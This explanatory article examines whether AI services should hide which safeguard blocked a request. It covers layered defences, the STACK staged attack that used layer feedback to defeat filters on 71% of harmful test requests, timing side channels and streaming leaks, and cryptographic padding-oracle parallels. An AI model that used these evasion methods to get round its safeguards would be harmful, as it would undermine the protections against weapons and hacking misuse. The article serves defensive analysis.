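# Uniform refusal responses that hide which AI safeguard blocked a request

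## How requests are blocked and what a refusal can reveal

A uniform refusal looks the same to the user whichever of an AI service's safeguards caused it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and try to stop people from using the models to make weapons or break into computers. Several safeguards usually act on each request. Some security researchers argue that a refusal should not show which one blocked the request, because an attacker who knows this can defeat the safeguards one at a time. But the same information can help people with no bad intentions understand why the service refused their request and what they could change.

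*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of safeguard, or layers. The first is an input filter, a classifier (a program that sorts text, here into harmful and harmless) that reads the request and can block it before the model answers. The second is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline harmful requests. A model refusal is when the model declines in its own words. The third is an output filter, a classifier that reads the model's answer and can stop it from reaching the user.

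### One request, three places to stop it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. The input filter scores the request, and if the score is too high, the request never reaches the model. The user sees only a stock message, probably sooner than a full answer would have arrived.

If the request passes, the model may still decline. Its refusal is ordinary generated text, so the wording can vary between attempts, and it may not look like a refusal. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models with "safe-completions", an approach that aims for a safe answer instead of a yes-or-no judgement of the user's intent. The person asking about the chemical might then get a general account of purification without the details needed to carry it out.

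If the model answers in full, only the output filter can still block the answer. Fortune (2025) described what this can look like in the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with a stock apology.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper that goes with their summary, expresses the whole arrangement as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, q is the request and m(q) is the model's answer. The input filter gives the request a score in(q) and has a threshold s, and the output filter gives the answer a score out(m(q)) and has a threshold t. The user receives m(q) if in(q) < s and out(m(q)) < t, and otherwise receives an empty response.

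This formula has no separate term for a model refusal. A refusal is an m(q) that happens to be harmless, so the output filter lets it through. So even if a developer gives the two filters the same stock message, which is easy to do, that message will still differ from the model's own refusals.

### Why developers stack layers

Any single layer misses some attacks. Engineers in safety-critical fields often picture layered defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes in one slice ideally sit over solid parts of the next. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested safeguards on 100 harmful requests disguised in several ways. One safeguard blocked every request when the attacker added a fixed string of text, but none when a search algorithm had turned the requests into fluent prose. A developer who had tested it only against the fixed string would have seen no failures. A dedicated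 guard model was more consistent, blocking between 96% and 98% of requests whatever the disguise.

Developers can also design one layer to make up for another's weakness. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an input filter and an output filter that Anthropic built around its Claude models. The output filter sees only the answer, so an attacker could get past it by first setting up a code for the model to answer in. They therefore trained the input filter to block requests to set up such a code.

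Stacking safeguards also blocks more legitimate requests, because each request has to pass every layer and each layer adds its own false positives (legitimate requests that it blocks). Sharma and colleagues measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic, and 23.7% more computation. On a service with millions of users, that increase in refusals will turn away a lot of people.

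### Filters that read unfinished answers

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that needs the complete text would make the user wait until the answer is finished, and *Predict, Don't React* (2026) counts this delay as a limitation of most existing moderation tools. The filter could be rerun as the text grows, but it would waste computation by processing the same words each time. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) proposes a monitor that processes each new piece of text as the model generates it and can stop the answer midway.

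Sharma and colleagues' output filter works on the same principle. After every token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. In training, every opening stretch of a harmful example was labelled "harmful", even if it contained nothing harmful yet, so the filter learns to predict harm before it appears.

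This way of delivering text, called streaming, both helps and hinders attackers. The user has already seen whatever came before the cut, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that an attacker could collect the beginnings of several blocked answers and piece together much of the forbidden text. During Anthropic's tests, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. However, an attacker can no longer fool the filter with a misleading passage at the end of the answer, because the filter reaches the harmful part first.

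Streaming can reveal which safeguard blocked a request, even if every refusal has the same wording. When an answer breaks off halfway, the input filter must have let the request through and the model must have started answering, so unless the connection dropped, the output filter stopped it. To hide this, the provider would have to hold text back until the output filter had checked it, which would lose some of the speed that streaming provides.

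Newer systems separate the layers less clearly. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code, or to have the model answer in riddles that made sense only next to the question. In response, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced an "exchange classifier" in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It first reads the request alone, then reads the answer, as it is generated, together with the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of filters. That is about half the rate, but the estimate is rough because it rests on only two findings.

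In the production version of this system, a check that uses very little compute screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger set of classifiers. When one classifier checks both inputs and outputs, it makes little sense to ask whether the input filter or the output filter acted. An outsider can still see whether the block came before any text appeared or after some of it.

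### What a refusal discloses, and to whom

A response can reveal that the service intervened, which layer blocked the request (layer attribution), and the policy category, which is the subject area the block falls under, such as cybersecurity or biology. A provider can disclose either the layer or the category without the other, but disclosing either one also reveals that the service intervened. Real services disclose quite different combinations of the three.

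Some of the clearest examples come from China, where the law requires chatbots to censor. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 politically sensitive questions to five chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each test five times. They recorded both what appeared on the screen and the network traffic (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026).

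- Qwen, from the company Alibaba, showed a warning that "output text data may contain inappropriate content". The user learned which layer had acted and nothing about the subject.
- Baidu-Chat sometimes displayed only the first word or two of an answer. A user could easily take that for a technical fault and never learn that the service had intervened.

American services differ in what their refusals reveal. The Claude API reports the policy area of a blocked request, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. One OpenAI notice, "This content can't be shown", gives neither the subject nor the safeguard layer that blocked it. The company's help page explains that either the request or the response may have triggered the check.

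Knowing which safeguard blocked a request matters to ordinary users because the cause may not be anything they wrote. DeepSeek's output filter repeatedly blocked answers to the question "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because they contained the name Xi Jinping. Rewording the question would not have helped much. Claude's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* points out.

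A refusal may look uniform to one person and not to another, because they receive different information. The end user sees the screen, the developer who built the application receives data from the provider's interface, and the provider's own staff can consult internal records. On DeepSeek's screen, for example, a block by the input filter looked the same as a block by the output filter or a refusal by the model, but Ablove and colleagues could tell them apart from the network traffic that reached the user's own computer.

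Developers often decide how much the end user learns. In its developer documentation, Anthropic warned that a refusal in the middle of an answer came with a marker but no message, and that the developer had to write one. But a developer may know hardly more than the user. In a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a user complained that the last prompt to produce the error had been "hello!". Cursor replied that the message came directly from Anthropic, that Cursor had no influence on the decision, and that the filter checks the whole conversation and the code as well as the latest message. The user still did not know which part had caused the block.

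Provider staff are better placed to find out which safeguard blocked a request. OpenAI asks customers who think a block is a mistake to send the exact message, the time and the request ID, presumably so that someone can look up what happened. A uniform refusal need not hide the layer from staff, since the provider can record it internally while leaving it out of the response. It is harder to share this information with outside developers while keeping it from attackers. If anyone can open a developer account, attackers can see whatever the provider tells developers, even if end users see very little.

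### Attackers who learn from each response

Researchers often test safeguards with a fixed list of harmful prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes defences look stronger than they are, and that tests should use adaptive attackers, who spend considerable resources changing their strategy to counter the particular defence. In practice, such an attacker tries some prompts, judges from the responses which came closest to working, revises those and tries again. Any detail in a refusal that helps the attacker judge how close an attempt came will therefore speed up this process.

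A refusal that reveals which layer blocked a request lets an attacker work past the layers one at a time, which is called a staged attack. In a made-up example, an attacker has 100 possible tricks for each of three layers (the input filter, the model and the output filter), and exactly one trick per layer works. If refusals show which layer acted, the attacker can find the working trick for each layer in turn, in at most 300 attempts. If all refusals look the same, the attacker can't tell an attempt with two correct tricks from one with none, and may have to try as many as a million combinations.

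In practice, one trick can stop another from working, and an attacker can reuse tricks that worked against some other system, so the advantage of hiding which layer blocked a request is surely smaller than the ratio of those two numbers.

McKenzie and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford, introduced terms for how much access an attacker has to the separate layers:

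- With **separable access** the attacker can run each layer alone and see its result. OpenAI, for instance, offers a moderation classifier as a service in its own right, and if a chatbot used that same classifier as its input filter, an attacker could practise on it without touching the chatbot. Separable access to every layer is unrealistic for a commercial product, since someone who could run the model alone would have no reason to fight the filters. But an attacker may have it for a similar system and carry the results over.
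- With **semi-separable access** the attacker can query only the whole system but can tell which layer blocked each query. A chatbot that gives one fixed sentence when a filter acts, and a freshly worded reply when the model declines, lets the attacker distinguish the filters from the model. Response time may then separate the input filter from the output filter.
- With **inseparable access** the attacker can query only the whole system and cannot tell which layer blocked a query. A chatbot would have to return the same words after the same delay in every case, with no other difference that the attacker could measure.

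These terms don't cover how much the attacker sees of each layer's inner workings, which McKenzie and colleagues treat separately. Their main experiment assumed that the attacker had semi-separable access and got only a yes or no from each filter. Their staged attack still obtained harmful answers to 71% of the test requests. They considered semi-separable access realistic because, at the time, the Claude Opus 4 API revealed which layer had blocked a request.

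They also doubt that providers can fully achieve inseparable access. Computer systems tend to have side channels, which are unintended sources of information such as response time, and researchers have used timing alone to attack encryption that was secure in theory. Identical wording is therefore only part of what a uniform refusal requires. If a provider did remove the side channels, an attacker would go from semi-separable to inseparable access, but developers and ordinary users would also be unable to tell which layer blocked a request.

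## Uniform error messages in TLS and in login forms

In the late 1990s, cryptographers began to worry about what error messages reveal. Much of their experience comes from TLS (Transport Layer Security, formerly SSL), the protocol that encrypts traffic between a web browser and a website. A TLS server runs several checks on each incoming message, and some early servers returned a different error code depending on which check had failed. An attacker could then use the server as an oracle, a system that leaks information through its responses to chosen queries. The first remedy was to send the same error code for every failure, much like a uniform refusal.

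### How a padding error gives away a message

Many ciphers encrypt text in blocks of fixed size. AES, the most widely used, has 16-byte blocks. When a message doesn't fill its last block, the sender adds padding. In a common scheme, each padding byte holds the number of bytes added, so a message that is three bytes short ends in 3, 3, 3. TLS would use 2, 2, 2 instead, which makes no difference to the attack. The receiver decrypts the message, checks that the padding has the right form and removes it.

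If the sender encrypted each block by itself, equal blocks of text would produce equal blocks of ciphertext (the encrypted text), and an eavesdropper could see the repetition. Cipher-block chaining, or CBC, avoids this. Before encrypting a block, the sender combines it with the previous block of ciphertext using XOR, an operation that compares two bytes bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. A second XOR with the same byte restores the original. To recover a block of text P(i), the receiver runs the cipher backwards on the ciphertext block C(i) and XORs the result with the ciphertext block before it:

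P(i) = D(C(i)) ⊕ C(i−1)

An attacker who intercepts the traffic can't compute D without the secret key. But they can replace C(i−1) with any value, and each bit they change flips the same bit of the decrypted text.

TLS messages also carry a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that depends on the message and a secret key and lets the receiver detect tampering. In CBC mode, TLS servers checked the padding first and the MAC afterwards. A forged message would practically always fail, but it could fail at either check. Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), showed that an attacker who knows which check failed can read the text, as follows:

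1. The attacker takes the ciphertext block they want to read, puts a made-up block in front of it and sends both to the server.
2. The server decrypts the target block and XORs the result with the made-up block. The outcome is gibberish, which almost never ends in valid padding, so the server returns a padding error.
3. The attacker changes the last byte of the made-up block and tries again. A byte has 256 possible values, and for one of them the gibberish ends in 1, which is valid padding of length one. The server moves on to the MAC and returns a MAC error instead.
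4. Suppose this happened when the last byte of the made-up block was 90. The last byte of D must then be 90 ⊕ 1 = 91. The attacker XORs that with the last byte of the genuine preceding block, which they intercepted. If it was 62, the original text ended in 91 ⊕ 62 = 101, the code for the letter "e".
5. The attacker now sets the last byte of the made-up block to 91 ⊕ 2 = 89, so that the gibberish ends in 2, and varies the byte before it until the server accepts the padding 2, 2. That gives them the second-to-last letter, and so on to the front of the block.

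In the third step, the gibberish occasionally ends in 2, 2 by chance. The attacker can rule this out by changing the neighbouring byte and checking that the padding is still valid.

Each byte takes at most 256 guesses, so a block of 16 bytes takes about 4,096 queries, and half that on average. If the attacker could only find out whether a guess at the whole block was right, they would face 2^128 possibilities, a number with 39 digits. The gap arises in the same way as the one between 300 attempts and a million in the example of three safeguards: the attacker adds up the difficulty of the parts instead of multiplying it. (Real text is easier to guess than random bytes, so 2^128 overstates the protection for something like a password.)

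### The warning of 1998

Vaudenay extended an older idea to a different kind of encryption. Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (1998) describes an attack on the step at the start of an SSL connection in which the browser sends the server a secret. The browser encrypted this secret with RSA, which lets anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of the private key decrypt it. Before encryption, the message had to begin with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight non-zero bytes and then a zero byte.

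RSA lets an attacker multiply the hidden message by a number of their choice without decrypting it. If the server accepts the product's format, the attacker knows that the product starts with the bytes 0 and 2. It must therefore lie in a narrow range, which rules out most candidates for the original message. The attacker repeats this with new multipliers until one candidate remains. Bleichenbacher expected this to take about a million queries, and in his experiments it took between 300,000 and 2 million.

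A signature inside the encrypted message would stop the attacker from producing a message that the server fully accepts. Bleichenbacher warned that this would not be enough if the server returned different errors for a malformed message and a bad signature. He also foresaw that identical errors might not be enough, since a server that goes on to check the signature takes longer to reply. A colleague, Hal Finney, looked at three SSL servers for him. One checked only the format, another made all the checks but sent different alerts for different failures, and the third made all the checks and sent alerts that did not reveal which check had failed.

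### One alert, and then the clock

TLS 1.0 nevertheless defined separate alerts for bad padding and a bad MAC. Vaudenay still thought his attack was impractical against TLS, because the server ended the session after the first error and both sides then needed new keys. He called this a "bomb oracle" because a wrong guess destroys it. WTLS, a relative of TLS for early mobile phones, was more vulnerable. It usually kept the session open after an error to spare the phones' weak processors, and it sent the padding error unencrypted. IPsec, another protocol, only logged the error and sent no message. Vaudenay suspected that even the absence of an error message could give an attacker the one bit they needed.

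Makers of TLS software soon switched to the same alert for padding and MAC errors, and the alerts were encrypted anyway. Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues, in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (2003), got around both protections by timing the server's responses. The server computed the MAC only if the padding was valid, so MAC errors took longer to arrive. The researchers made their forged messages as long as the protocol allowed to lengthen this computation. On a local network, padding errors then arrived after 21.57 milliseconds on average and MAC errors after 23.63.

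TLS ends a session when it receives an invalid message, so Canvel and colleagues attacked a password that the mail program sends again in every session. Microsoft's Outlook Express logged in to the mail server separately for each folder, every five minutes by default, and it detected the broken connections but kept logging in. Trying likely passwords from a dictionary reduced the number of sessions needed, to a calculated 166 for an even chance of finding the password. With five folders and a check every minute, that takes about half an hour.

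In response, OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS software, began computing a MAC even after the padding check had failed, starting in February 2003. The OpenSSL project described the resulting timing as "(nearly) uniform". The standards changed more slowly. TLS 1.1, from 2006, recommended a single error, but a passage quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2006) still permitted the separate padding alert. TLS 1.2 banned that alert, yet Mozilla's security library NSS kept sending it in TLS connections until the developer briansmith pointed this out in a bug report, *NSS should not send the decryption_failed alert*.

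### Lucky Thirteen

A server that computes a MAC after a padding failure doesn't know which bytes the MAC should cover, because the padding marks where the message ends. The TLS 1.1 and 1.2 specifications recommended computing the MAC as if there were no padding. This left a small timing difference, since a MAC over more data takes longer, but the specifications described it as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

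AlFardan and Paterson, in *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), exploited a small timing difference in TLS. The hash function inside the MAC processes its input in chunks, and for certain message lengths, two bytes of correct padding shorten the input just enough to save one chunk. This depends on the 13 bytes of header data that TLS includes in the calculation, hence the name. Skipping the chunk saves only a few hundred processor cycles, less than a millionth of a second, but the researchers could detect the difference from a machine on the same local network by timing many error messages and averaging out the noise.

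In its basic form, the attack needed about 2^23 sessions (8.4 million) to recover one block. Malicious code running in the victim's browser could reduce this to an estimated 8,192 sessions for each byte of a login cookie. AlFardan and Paterson told the public that the attacks posed no significant danger to ordinary users in their current form. The uniform alert and nearly uniform timing had therefore made attacks harder. Vaudenay's method needs a few thousand queries when the errors are visible, but with the errors hidden, an attacker needed millions of sessions and a position close to the server. Still, every implementation they examined was vulnerable to the new attacks, a variant of them or, in one case, an old attack, and the standard's designers had misjudged the danger. Another group of researchers had found essentially the same timing difference and dismissed it as too small to measure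 over a network.

AlFardan and Paterson explain that adding a random delay to each response doesn't work as a defence, because an attacker can take more samples until the delays average out. Proper repairs were easy to get wrong, and the one OpenSSL adopted for Lucky Thirteen introduced a new bug in its code for processors with built-in AES support. *Curious padding oracle in OpenSSL* (2016) shows that a message of 32 padding bytes, each specifying far more padding than the message contained, made the server return a different alert from the usual one. An attacker could again tell errors apart just by reading the alerts, thirteen years after OpenSSL had started to equalise the timing.

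### What ROBOT found on the live internet

The designers of TLS responded similarly to Bleichenbacher's attack. They kept the vulnerable RSA format and told programmers how to hide its failures. When decryption fails, the server should continue with a random secret. The connection then fails a few steps later, at the same point and with the same alert as when an attacker sends a well-formed message without knowing the secret inside it. This is more thorough than rewording an error, because the server goes through the same steps in both cases.

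In *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018) tested whether servers on the internet gave uniform responses. Their scanner sent each server five messages, one correct and four with different faults, and compared the responses. They roughly estimated that 2.8% of the million most popular domains leaked information through differences in their responses, as did 27 of the top 100, including Facebook and PayPal. The share was higher among the top 100 because large sites often used equipment from F5, a vendor whose products had the flaw. To prove that the flaw could be exploited, the researchers signed a message with the private key of Facebook's website without obtaining the key.

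Some of the leaking servers sent exactly the alert that the standard prescribed, but leaked through behavior that their implementers had apparently not thought of as part of the message. Some F5 devices sent the alert once for a well-formed message and twice for a malformed one. Other products closed the connection in one case and let it time out in the other. Facebook patched its servers within a week but needed a second patch, because when the scanner held back the last messages of the exchange, the patched servers waited for them only if decryption had succeeded. Cisco declined to fix one affected product, which it had stopped supporting in 2013, and the product's owners couldn't switch off the vulnerable method because the device offered no other.

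The causes of these leaks are specific to TLS, but the leaks keep returning for a more general reason. To make two failures look identical, a programmer has to find every way they might differ, while an attacker needs to find only one. Anyone who later optimizes the code or adds a feature can reintroduce a leak without noticing, because the software still works correctly for honest users.

### Why authenticated encryption ended the problem

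Padding attacks rely on the server decrypting a forged message and examining the result before detecting the forgery. Vaudenay proposed that the receiver verify who sent the message before checking its padding. *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (Black and Urtubia, 2002) concludes by recommending authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy and protection against tampering in one scheme. The ImperialViolet blog post *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) recommends applying authentication after encryption, which TLS "famously did the wrong way round".

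With authenticated encryption, the sender attaches a tag that only someone with the secret key can produce, and the receiver checks it first. If an attacker changes even one bit, the tag no longer matches and the receiver discards the message. Every forgery now fails at the same check, regardless of its padding. The server could even reply "this message is a forgery", because the attacker already knows that. Programmers still have to avoid comparing the tags byte by byte and stopping at the first mismatch, which would create a new timing leak, but they no longer have to make different failures look the same.

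TLS 1.2 had offered authenticated encryption since 2008, but AlFardan and Paterson cite a January 2013 survey in which only 11.4% of 200,000 websites supported that version. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed CBC mode and the RSA key exchange. Böck and colleagues point out that an attacker may still be able to use a forgotten old server against a modern one if both share the same RSA key.

A correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) illustrates the difference between reducing a leak and removing it. An official survey of attacks on TLS had said that version 1.0 "mitigated" Bleichenbacher's attack. The corrected text says that version 1.0 "first addressed" it, closing the leak through error messages but opening a possible one through timing.

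### "Wrong username or password"

Most people know uniform errors from login forms. Someone who mistypes their password often sees the message "Incorrect username or password", even though the website could easily show which one is wrong.

A login form that gives the same message for an unknown address and a wrong password makes it harder for attackers to find out who has an account. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 email addresses, 50 of which belong to customers of a shop, and a list of 1,000 common passwords. If the form has a separate message for unknown addresses, the attacker needs 10,000 attempts to find the 50 customers and at most 50,000 more to try every password on them. If the message is always the same, the attacker may have to try 10 million combinations. On some sites, such as those of clinics or dating services, revealing who has an account is harmful in itself because that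 information is private.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for web developers, recommends in its Authentication Cheat Sheet that login forms show the same generic message whether the username is unknown, the password is wrong or the account is locked. It extends the advice to password resets and new registrations, since hiding which addresses have accounts on the login form achieves little if the sign-up page shows that an address is "already in use". Response times can also reveal which usernames exist. Websites deliberately use slow calculations to check passwords, so a site that skips the calculation for unknown usernames responds to them faster.

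The generic message can be a nuisance for honest users. Someone who registered with an old email address may try one password after another and lock the account, when a hint about the address would have solved the problem. OWASP acknowledges in its guidance that legitimate users may get confused and give up, and leaves developers to weigh this against the sensitivity of the application.

That trade-off is smaller in TLS. A browser that works properly doesn't send malformed padding, so uniform alerts rarely affect ordinary users and mainly annoy engineers who are looking for a fault. Login errors often affect honest users, because people mistype passwords all the time. AI filters are more like login forms, because honest users trigger them too.

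A password reset page can tell the owner of an email address whether an account exists without telling strangers. The page shows everyone the same sentence, such as "if this address has an account, we have sent a link", and the site emails the useful details to that address. This works because the site has a second channel that reaches only the person entitled to the information. An AI company has no such channel if the person asking why a request failed may also be the attacker.

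### How far the comparison with AI refusals holds

Staged attacks on AI safeguards, like padding attacks, rely on the attacker being able to see partial progress. But the two cases differ in several ways that affect how much protection a uniform refusal can offer.

A padding attack recovers a specific secret, the encrypted text, and ends once the attacker has read it. An AI filter has no secret key, and the attacker is looking for any wording that gets through, of which there may be a great many. A trick that gets one harmful request past a filter may also work for others until the developer retrains the filter, whereas reading one encrypted block doesn't help with the next.

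AI safeguards make statistical errors, whereas a padding check always gives the same verdict on the same message. A model may refuse a request once and answer it on the second try, so an attacker has to repeat queries to measure their progress, much as Canvel and colleagues averaged their noisy timings. This slows an attack that works through the layers one at a time, but the same errors make a blind attack easier. Hiding the error helps so much in cryptography because nobody guesses a 16-byte block by luck. If one trick in ten got past each of three layers, and the layers failed independently, blind attempts would succeed about once in a thousand, while working layer by layer would take about 30 attempts on average. Hiding the layer would then multiply the attacker's work by about 33, which is useful, but a script could still make a thousand attempts in an afternoon.

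A uniform refusal also cannot hide success. In a padding attack, the server rejects almost every forged message, so in principle all its responses can look alike. An AI service has to answer the requests it accepts, so the attacker can always tell whether a request was refused, and for some requests a single answer is all they want. Login forms have the same weakness because they must let people in when the password is right. Websites therefore also limit the number of attempts or ask for a second proof of identity.

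The largest difference is that nobody knows of an equivalent of authenticated encryption for AI requests. A TLS server can reject forgeries before examining them because honest senders have a key and attackers don't. A chatbot is supposed to accept text from strangers, and an honest person and an attacker may type the same words, so no authentication tag could separate their requests. A company can verify who its customers are, but a verified customer can still misuse the service or lose control of their account. AI developers therefore have to rely, at least for now, on the approach that TLS eventually abandoned, which is to hide the differences between failures and fix leaks as people find them.

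### Is this security through obscurity?

Security engineers distrust protections that depend on attackers not knowing how a system works. They usually cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key should be secret, since a key is easier to change than a whole system. On this view, a company that hides which safeguard blocked a request is relying on obscurity. Attackers will eventually work out the arrangement, and until then the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find and report weak safeguards.

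Withholding feedback on each query is different from keeping a design secret. The TLS standards and OpenSSL's source code are public, so an attacker can read exactly how the server checks padding and MAC, and in which order. The single alert hides the result of those checks for one particular message. An AI company could likewise publish how its filters work, as Anthropic did in some detail for its classifiers, and still return the same refusal every time. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this, just as it allows a login form not to report which characters of a password were right.

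In practice the objection still has some force against AI safeguards, though it applies more to the filters than to the refusals. Publishing the complete source code of a TLS server would not make its users less safe as long as the keys stayed private, but a filter has no small, replaceable part that serves as a key. If someone published a company's filters with all their internal parameters, attackers could make unlimited practice attempts on a private copy, and a uniform refusal from the live service would hide very little from them.

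Uniform responses also hinder outside scrutiny more in AI services than in TLS. Böck and colleagues could test a million domains because the TLS standard specifies how a correct server must respond, so any difference between responses counted as a fault. No such standard exists for AI refusals. A researcher who receives the same refusal for every blocked request can measure how often the whole service fails, but can't tell the company which layer to repair unless it shares its records.

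## The 2025 experiment on attacking safeguards one layer at a time

Much of the argument for uniform refusals comes from STACK (short for "staged attack"), an experiment that McKenzie and colleagues released in June 2025 and published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI-26, a large AI conference. They built the whole system themselves, so they could see which layer blocked each request. An attack that used this information got harmful answers to 71% of the test requests, while an attack prepared on a different system got them for 33%. The experiment can't show that hiding the layer accounts for this 38-point difference.

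### The system under attack

The researchers put an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba that anyone can download. They compared six classifiers for the filters, all based on freely available models. The best was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google, which they prompted with instructions and two examples to classify texts as dangerous or not. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had built from Gemma 2 for this task.

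The output filter received only the answer. McKenzie and colleagues chose this over a filter that also received the request, because text that fooled the input filter might fool the output filter too.

A filter that blocks everything stops every attack, so a fair test has to fix how many harmless requests the system may refuse. McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that each pair of filters blocked about 15% of 4,000 harmless requests. Some of these requests came from a collection that models often refuse by mistake, so the rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower. Still, the researchers call 15% impractically high for most applications, so the test favoured the defence.

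The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a set of questions about causing harm with various weapons. Its designers chose questions that nobody can answer without giving dangerous information. Many of the 313 requests in an older test set, StrongREJECT, could have an innocent purpose, so a filter that lets a reworded version through has not clearly made a mistake.

Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was not a refusal and got full marks for being both specific and convincing. Each attack could try the same request many times (up to 40 for the three attacks in the table below) and needed only one success.

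### What the attackers could observe

PAP, the strongest conventional attack, ignores the responses to its attempts. It got harmful answers to 99% of the ClearHarm requests when the model had no filters. Its success rate was 84% with Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta, 13% with ShieldGemma, and 0% with the Gemma 2 filters. Two other published attacks also scored 0% against the Gemma 2 filters, despite having 200 and 1,000 attempts at each request. So layering worked very well against attackers who ignored feedback.

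The staged attack did use feedback. The attackers had semi-separable access, so they learned which layer had blocked each request but got no scores from the filters. They had to get past the input filter before they could test the output filter, because a request that the input filter blocks never reaches the later layers. Testing the output filter was slow because the model had to write something each time. The output filter took up 436 of the 507 hours of computing on an H100 (a powerful AI chip). The researchers estimated the total cost at around $1,000, excluding the considerable cost of finding good settings.

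The researchers don't report how many queries the attack took, but the settings they list imply roughly a quarter of a million yes-or-no responses for a single run against the input filter, and they made 20 such runs. The operator of a commercial service might well have noticed that many queries.

The attackers finished four versions, and the 71% result comes from the best one. The others did worse, even though each of their parts had worked well separately. The parts also interfered with each other. With no filters, the staged attack did worse than PAP because the material aimed at the filters made the model's answers less useful.

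For the attack that scored 33%, the researchers first built a substitute for the target pipeline. They controlled the substitute completely, so they could read the exact score each filter gave. Its filters used a different model, Qwen3, with much simpler instructions. The researchers then used what they had prepared against the original system. This took 15 GPU-hours, or about $30.

| | PAP | Staged attack | Attack prepared on a substitute |
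|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback while preparing | None used | Which layer of the target blocked, yes or no | Exact scores from the substitute's filters |
| Separate tests of the target's filters | No | No | Yes, to choose the final candidates |
| Reported computing time | Not given | 507 GPU-hours | 15 GPU-hours |
| Success on ClearHarm | 0% | 71% | 33% |

### Why 71% against 33% does not measure the effect of uniform refusals

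Measuring how much protection a uniform refusal adds would require comparing two attackers who differ only in whether they can see which layer blocked a request. The attackers who scored 71% and 33% differed in nearly everything else. The staged attack had only yes-or-no feedback, while the other attacker practised on a substitute system that gave exact scores, which are far more informative. The staged attack also had 34 times as much computing time, and the two attacks used different training data and settings.

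The attack that scored 33% did not face a uniform refusal. To save time, the researchers picked their best candidates by testing them on the target's filters one at a time. This step relied on separable access, which the staged attackers did not have, although the paper's abstract presents the result as evidence for attacks "with no access to the target pipeline". McKenzie and colleagues note that attackers could in principle test combinations of candidates against the whole pipeline instead, treating the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which one finds the best of several options by trying them. With ten candidates for each filter, they would have had up to 100 pairs to consider instead of 20 separate candidates. That is more work but not prohibitive, so testing the filters separately may have affected the time needed more than the result, though no run of the experiment checked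 this.

The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 38 points. The 33% figure is too high for an attacker facing a uniform refusal if the separate tests helped much, but too low if that attacker would spend 507 hours instead of 15. The longer attack seems likely because the extra hours cost less than $1,000.

The gap between 0% and 71% also doesn't isolate the effect of revealing the layer, because PAP and the staged attack differ in method as well as in their use of feedback. PAP ignores all responses, so it would have scored 0% whether or not the refusals revealed the layer. In their summary, McKenzie and colleagues call the layer information "critical" to the staged attack. This is true of the attack as designed, since each step waits for a signal that one particular layer has let a request through. They did not try to redesign the attack to work without that signal.

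The staged attack's 71% success rate fell, in the worst case, to somewhere above 30% when the researchers replaced Qwen3-14B with three other models, or ClearHarm with StrongREJECT. The choice of model and test set may therefore affect the result about as much as the choice between the two attacks.

The study shows, more narrowly, that a system which stops every conventional attack can still fail badly against attackers who see which layer acts, even if they learn nothing else about how it works. Attackers with a substitute can also do real damage. McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking the layers separately, though partly with other methods, so the general approach isn't limited to their own test system.

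### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A better experiment would give two groups of attackers the same pipeline, thresholds, requests and judge. Both groups would have the same knowledge of the design, substitutes to practise on, number of queries and computing time. One group would see which layer blocked each attempt, and the other would see a uniform refusal with no side channels. The experimenters would decide beforehand how many runs to make and how to pick the final version, because the best of four runs will look better than a typical one.

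It is less clear whether both groups should use the same method. If they do, the experiment measures how much that method depends on knowing which layer blocked a request. But a staged attack makes little sense for attackers who can't see the stages, and requiring them to use one would make uniform refusals look more effective than they are. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues similarly criticized tests that don't let attackers adapt to the defence. A provider deciding what to disclose would learn more if each group could choose its best method within the same budget.

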